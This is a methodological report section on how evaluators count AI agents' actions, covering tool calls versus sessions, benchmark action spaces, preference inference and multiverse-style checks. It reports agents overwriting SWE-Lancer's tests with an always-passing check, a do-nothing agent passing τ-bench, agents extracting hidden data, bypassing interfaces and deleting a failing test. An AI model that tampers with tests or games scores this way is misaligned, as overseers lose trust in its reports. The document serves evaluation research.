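Studies of ordinary use often have no incident to start from, so researchers need a unit that applies to any agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the tool call. It sampled 998,481 calls that customers' agents had made through the company's public API, and used Claude to judge the risk of each call and whether a person was involved. Claude classed 0.8% of the calls as apparently irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

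The researchers chose the tool call as their unit of counting because customers build their agents in many different ways, and Anthropic has no reliable way to link separate requests into one session. Counting tool calls avoids guessing where a session begins and ends, but it doesn't show how calls combine into longer courses of action. For example, an agent might copy a customer list in one call and post it publicly in another. A classifier that judges each call separately could classify both as harmless and miss the connection.

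A rate per call also doesn't determine a rate per session. Suppose every session has 100 calls and, as in the study, 0.8% of all calls are irreversible. That is an average of 80 irreversible calls per 100 sessions. The share of sessions containing at least one could be anywhere from 0.8%, if those calls filled whole sessions, to 80%, if no session had more than one.

The researchers also point out that sampling by tool call gives more weight to agents that take many small steps. Software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls. Suppose one coding session uses 50 calls, while each of ten customer service sessions uses five. Coding accounts for half of the 100 calls but only one of the 11 sessions, or 9%. TechRadar reported the share of tool calls correctly, but also said it showed that developers use Claude far more than people in customer service or sales do. A share of tool calls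 isn't enough to establish that, though it may be true.

Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its own coding product. For these sessions, the researchers also used the turn as a unit. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn took about 45 seconds, while the longest 0.1% took more than 45 minutes at their peak, so two turns can contain very different amounts of work.

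Interruption rates per turn and per session can move in opposite directions. New users interrupted Claude in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. These results concern different groups, but one user could show both trends. A user who goes from interrupting 5% of turns in a 100-turn session to 9% in a 33-turn session interrupts about three times per session instead of five.

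A later Anthropic study of Claude Code covers about 400,000 sessions from 235,000 people, so it could report results by session or by person. AISI's report and Anthropic's review of its own runs also give enough information to count the affected runs. The sample of tool calls doesn't link calls from the same session, so nobody can tell whether its roughly 8,000 apparently irreversible actions came from 8,000 sessions or a few hundred.

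## How evaluation protocols fix an action space

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing agents. Its designers can choose the units of action before any agent runs, whereas an evaluator who works from logs has to use the units that the software happened to record. The designers decide what the agent can do and which results affect its score, and both decisions shape any later count of its actions.

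### What current benchmarks let an agent do

In *OSWorld* (2024), a benchmark for operating desktop software, the action space covers every mouse and keyboard action. The agent performs these actions by writing short programs with the Python library PyAutoGUI. It can also choose WAIT, DONE or, if it considers the task infeasible, FAIL. *AgentHijack* (2026), which tests agents' robustness to corrupted environments, notes that OSWorld supports a second action space. *AgentHijack* mainly uses PyAutoGUI, for practical reasons unrelated to how actions should be counted. Most comparable work uses it, and the prompt then needs fewer definitions.

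*OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) offers a similar choice for desktop computers. The agent either writes PyAutoGUI code or picks from 11 types of action, such as clicking, dragging and typing. To enter a formula in a spreadsheet, it can write one block of code that clicks a cell, types the formula and presses Enter. With the fixed list, this takes three actions, or two if the agent uses the option to select the cell as part of the typing action. The same program checks the result either way, so the score doesn't show how many actions the agent took.

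The fixed list includes DONE and FAIL, which end the run. An agent that picked uniformly among the 11 types would have a 2/11 (18%) chance of stopping at each step. It would last 5.5 steps on average, while people needed about 68 steps per task. Its score would be close to zero, partly because it would stop so early.

WAIT lets the screen settle and uses up one step. It isn't an action under Serafini and colleagues' definition, which requires an action to change the environment or the people in it. The desktop list has no entry for asking the user a question or for refusing. An agent that objected to a task would probably choose FAIL, and an evaluator would have to read the attached message to tell whether the agent was unable or unwilling to do the task.

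A prompt can also list an action but discourage the agent from using it. The prompt in *Spider2-V* (2024), a benchmark of data science and engineering work, lists FAIL but tells the agent not to use it easily and to try its best. That instruction could explain a low rate of giving up.

*OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adds a way for the agent to question a simulated user who knows a limited set of facts about the task. Six of the 108 tasks test whether the agent notices a gap or conflict and asks about it. In one of them, an application for a visa document, weaker agents submitted incomplete forms when they could have asked for the missing financial evidence. An evaluator can count this as a failure to ask, but in a benchmark with no way to ask, the same behaviour would not show whether the agent was willing to.

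Web benchmarks raise the same issues. WebArena combines clicks and typing with actions designed for browsing. Some of its tasks have "N/A" as the correct answer, and Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that the language model grading these tasks accepts an empty reply, so an agent can pass them by doing nothing. Mind2Web compares each of the agent's steps with a recorded sequence. Hartmann and Koller point out that this kind of scoring treats only one sequence as correct, although most tasks have several solutions.

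Coding benchmarks often score only the finished code. SWE-bench Verified, for example, runs tests on the change that the agent proposes. The commands that produced the change don't affect the score, and asking a question or refusing the task earns no credit by itself.

SWE-Lancer, another coding benchmark, lets the agent run Python scripts that can read and write any file. Its designers kept the tests in a password-protected archive, but Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could overwrite the tests without the password. It could replace them with a check that always passes and score 100% without solving any task. Running a script was one entry in the interface, but it let the agent tamper with the tests, which the designers presumably did not intend.

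τ-bench tests agents that deal with customers by calling tools, such as a function that changes a booking. Some requests are impossible by design, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse them. The benchmark gives credit if the database stays unchanged, so doing nothing counts as a correct refusal.

### Using the interface's list

The simplest way to fix an action space is to copy the list of calls from the interface. The evaluator then decides which parameter values to list separately and how to handle failed calls. In Hartmann and Koller's overview, 21 of 24 tasks use named actions with parameters, two accept Python code, and one accepts natural language.

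Calls can fail for different reasons. A call with the wrong type of parameter is invalid because it isn't in the action set. Other calls are valid but have no effect in the current state, such as trying to walk through a closed door or, for a coding agent, trying to delete a protected test. An evaluator who drops all failed calls as errors would lose the evidence that the agent tried to tamper with the test.

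Anyone who reads the same documentation can reproduce the interface's list of actions without judging what is good or what the agent wants. But the method works only if the interface's units suit the evaluator's question, and the interface can change while the task stays the same. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) ran the tasks of *OSWorld 2.0* with shell commands as well as mouse and keyboard actions, and kept the original scoring procedure. Because a script can replace many clicks, rates of misconduct per action aren't comparable between the two set-ups.

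A complete list can also be too long to use. Hartmann and Koller describe systems that keep only the most promising actions at each step, or shorten the list at the start to suit the goal. If such a filter removes "ask the user", the agent never had that option, even though the documentation lists it.

### Merging calls by their recorded effects

An evaluator can instead declare an outcome set, try each call from a copy of the same situation, and merge the calls that give the same recorded result. This requires an environment that can run the calls. Mind2Web provides only recorded sequences, so an evaluator can't use it to find out what a different click would have done.

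The method assumes that details outside the outcome set don't matter for the question. This assumption can fail, as it does in τ-bench, where a polite refusal, an empty reply and a crash all leave the database unchanged and so fall into one class. 38% of the airline requests are impossible, and an agent that returns nothing passes all of them. Zhu and colleagues note that this agent outperforms one built on GPT-4o, which solves 35% of the airline tasks. An outcome set that included the agent's reply would separate a refusal from an empty reply.

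A check of the finished work could miss unwanted changes elsewhere in the environment. Yuan and colleagues describe one agent that uploaded a project to a code-hosting site and exposed a secret key in one of its files. Another had about 398 MB of disk space left, downloaded 372 MB of audio and ended up with no free space. The researchers therefore added separate checks for side effects to some of the tasks, recording parts of the environment that the task shouldn't affect so that the evaluator can detect changes to them.

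Shen and colleagues evaluate part of the agent's path as well as the final state. Their simulated shops and banks record events such as an order or a transfer, so the evaluator can detect when an agent did something twice. Searching and switching tabs don't count unless the instructions ask for them. This rule is reasonable for scoring tasks but would suit a privacy study badly, since that might need a record of what the agent looked up.

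### Inferring what the agent distinguishes

Under a third approach, the evaluator would observe the agent, infer how much it values each call, and merge calls of equal value into one class.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that behaviour alone can't supply these values. The paper is about inferring human preferences, but its model covers any agent with a finite set of actions. The model consists of a reward function R, a policy π and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes.

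An explanation of the agent's behaviour is a pair (p, R) of a planner and a reward function for which p(R) = π, the agent's policy. Such a planner exists for any policy and any reward function, because p can ignore the reward and always produce π. So even someone who knows what the agent would do in every state can't rule out any reward function.

Suppose a coding agent always responds to the failing test by deleting it with the shell's remove command. Three explanations fit equally well:

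| Reward for the shell command | Reward for the other five commands | How the agent chooses | Classes of equal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Takes the highest reward | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | Follows a fixed habit | 1 |
| −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest reward | 2 |

Other reward functions group the commands into different classes. Since every reward function fits the agent's behaviour, that behaviour is compatible with every partition of the six commands, from one class containing all six to six classes of one command each.

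Explanations like the three in the table are among the simplest, so preferring simple explanations doesn't rule them out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and a program that contains the policy needs only a few more lines to produce any of the three. Simplicity also can't distinguish an agent that pursues its goals from one that has the opposite goals and always does the opposite of what they require, because reversing both the reward and the planner adds very little to the program.

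This part of the argument is weaker than the first. The length of a program depends on the programming language, so the result holds only for languages that meet the paper's definition of "reasonable". The claim that a sensible account of human preferences is more complex than these explanations rests on mostly qualitative arguments.

The paper concludes that inferring preferences requires "normative assumptions". These are assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, so an evaluator can make them without approving of anything the agent does. One common assumption is that an agent chooses better actions more often, as in the logit model. This assumption can mislead an evaluator when the agent's mistakes are systematic, because a repeated mistake looks like a preference.

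The result still allows some inferences about how an agent itself divides its actions. The model takes the set of actions as given, so the result doesn't show that listing the actions requires such assumptions. An evaluator can also find out which differences affect the agent's behaviour. For example, comparing one deletion tool with three requires no reward function, because it measures only how often the agent deletes the test.

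If the rate rises with three tools, however, the comparison can't show whether the agent values one of the new tools or is choosing carelessly from a longer list. Evidence from inside the model might help, but someone would still have to decide which internal patterns count as preferences. Behaviour alone can therefore support a count based on what an agent *responds to*, but counting by what it *cares about* requires a stated assumption about how the agent makes mistakes.

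### Applying a rubric of conduct

A rubric divides behaviour by rules about how the agent should act. The evaluator writes the categories, adds instructions for borderline cases, and has at least two reviewers label the same runs to see whether they agree. AISI's tally of actions outside the scope of a test is one example.

Yuan and colleagues reviewed 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They report that agents extracted hidden data from applications in about 14% of tasks and bypassed the visible interface in about 33%. We can't add these figures because the categories can overlap. An agent that uses a browser's programming functions to read an application's hidden data does both. To turn the rubric into a partition, the evaluator would need a rule for such cases or a third category for acts that fit both.

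The rubric assumes that agents ought to work through the visible interface. *LongHorizon-Harness* deliberately gives the agent a shell for running scripts and inspecting files, so reviewers who applied the rubric unchanged there would record authorised steps as misconduct. Even in the original set-up, authorised steps are hard to distinguish from misconduct, since GPT-5.5 used 78% of its budget on code, files and direct calls to software. Yuan and colleagues describe one task that agents could complete either through the visible interface or by editing the underlying data.

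### Testing a conclusion under several partitions

When more than one partition is defensible, an evaluator can check whether the choice matters. Psychologists do something similar in a multiverse analysis. They process the same data in every way they consider reasonable, for example with different rules for excluding participants, and report all the results. For an agent's actions, the procedure could be:

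1. Write down the conclusion to test.
2. Before looking at the results, list the partitions that someone could defend for this question, and give a reason for each.
3. Recalculate the result with every partition.
4. Publish all the results, including those that contradict the conclusion.

The following counts are invented. Two agents each attempt the failing-test task 200 times, and the evaluator records the first of the six commands that each agent uses. Agent A tampers in 116 runs (58%) and agent B in 30 (15%). With 95% confidence intervals, the plausible range is about 51–65% for A and 11–21% for B. The evaluator has declared four partitions:

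| Partition | Reason for it | Random baseline | Agent A (58%) | Agent B (15%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix, ask, tamper | The project's rules forbid both kinds of tampering | 33% | Above chance | Below chance |
| Fix, ask, edit, delete | They leave different files | 50% | Above chance | Below chance |
| The same, but with marked deletions separate | The next saved version can differ | 60% | Unclear | Below chance |
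| All six commands | The interface lists them separately | 67% | Below chance | Below chance |

Agent B tampers less often than chance under all four partitions. The claim that Agent A tampers more often than chance fails under at least one, so the evaluator should report A's rate without that claim. The evaluator can still say that A tampers more often than B, because the share of runs with tampering doesn't depend on how many entries are on the list.

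The outcome still depends on which partitions the evaluator accepts. The list with seven different patches, from the beginning of the report, has a baseline of 20%. This is within B's range, so including the list would make the conclusion about B unclear. No conclusion about chance can hold under every partition, because almost any baseline can be produced by some partition. The evaluator therefore needs a reason to leave a list out. Here, they could object that the longer list separates fixes by their content but treats all edits of the test as the same.

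Counting how many partitions support a conclusion would also be a mistake, because an evaluator could inflate the count by adding slightly different versions of a favourable list, just as the colleague added more ways of deleting a file. It is better to show each result with the reason for its partition.

The same check works for units of count. Yuan and colleagues report both tool calls and steps, and they tested two Claude models with one call per step and with several:

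| Model | Calls allowed per step | Tool calls per task | Steps per task | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | One | 190.5 | 190.5 | 18.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Several | 481.8 | 103 | 20.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One | 318.4 | 318.4 | 13.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Several | 597.1 | 160.7 | 18.2% |

Opus 4.8 took fewer actions than Opus 4.7 in both settings, whether we count calls or steps. But when allowed several calls per step, Opus 4.8 made 2.5 times as many calls in 46% fewer steps, so the effect on its action count depends on the unit.

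The unit also affects how much each agent could do. Every run was limited to 500 steps, so an agent that made one call per step could make at most 500 calls. Opus 4.7, which could make several calls per step, averaged almost 600. It therefore had more chances to break a rule in each run, which would skew a comparison of violations per run.

### What benchmark guidance asks developers to report

Zhu and colleagues wrote a checklist for agent benchmarks. Its three parts cover whether the tasks require the ability the benchmark is meant to measure, whether the scores reflect success, and what the developers report. When they applied it to ten widely used benchmarks, they found problems with the tasks in seven, with the scoring in seven, and with the reporting in all ten.

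Several items affect what an agent can do. Developers should specify tool versions in the prompt, detect interruptions to outside services, clear files from earlier tasks and keep the correct answers out of the agent's reach. Checking for this last item would have exposed the problem in SWE-Lancer. Under other items, developers should design tasks that an agent can't easily pass by guessing, measure statistical significance and include suitable baselines.

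Zhu and colleagues ran a do-nothing agent on τ-bench. It is a useful baseline because it doesn't choose from a list of actions, so splitting or merging actions on the list can't change its score. It reveals tasks that reward inaction, but it can't show whether an agent tampers more often than it would by chance.

None of the checklist's items asks developers to state the action space itself. In particular, they don't have to report:

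- what counts as one action, and whether a step can contain several;
- whether the agent can wait, ask, refuse or give up, and how each affects the score;
- whether failed calls count as actions;
- which list a random baseline chooses from, and with what probabilities.

Two teams could therefore follow the whole checklist and still publish random baselines of 50% and 67% for the same failing test.
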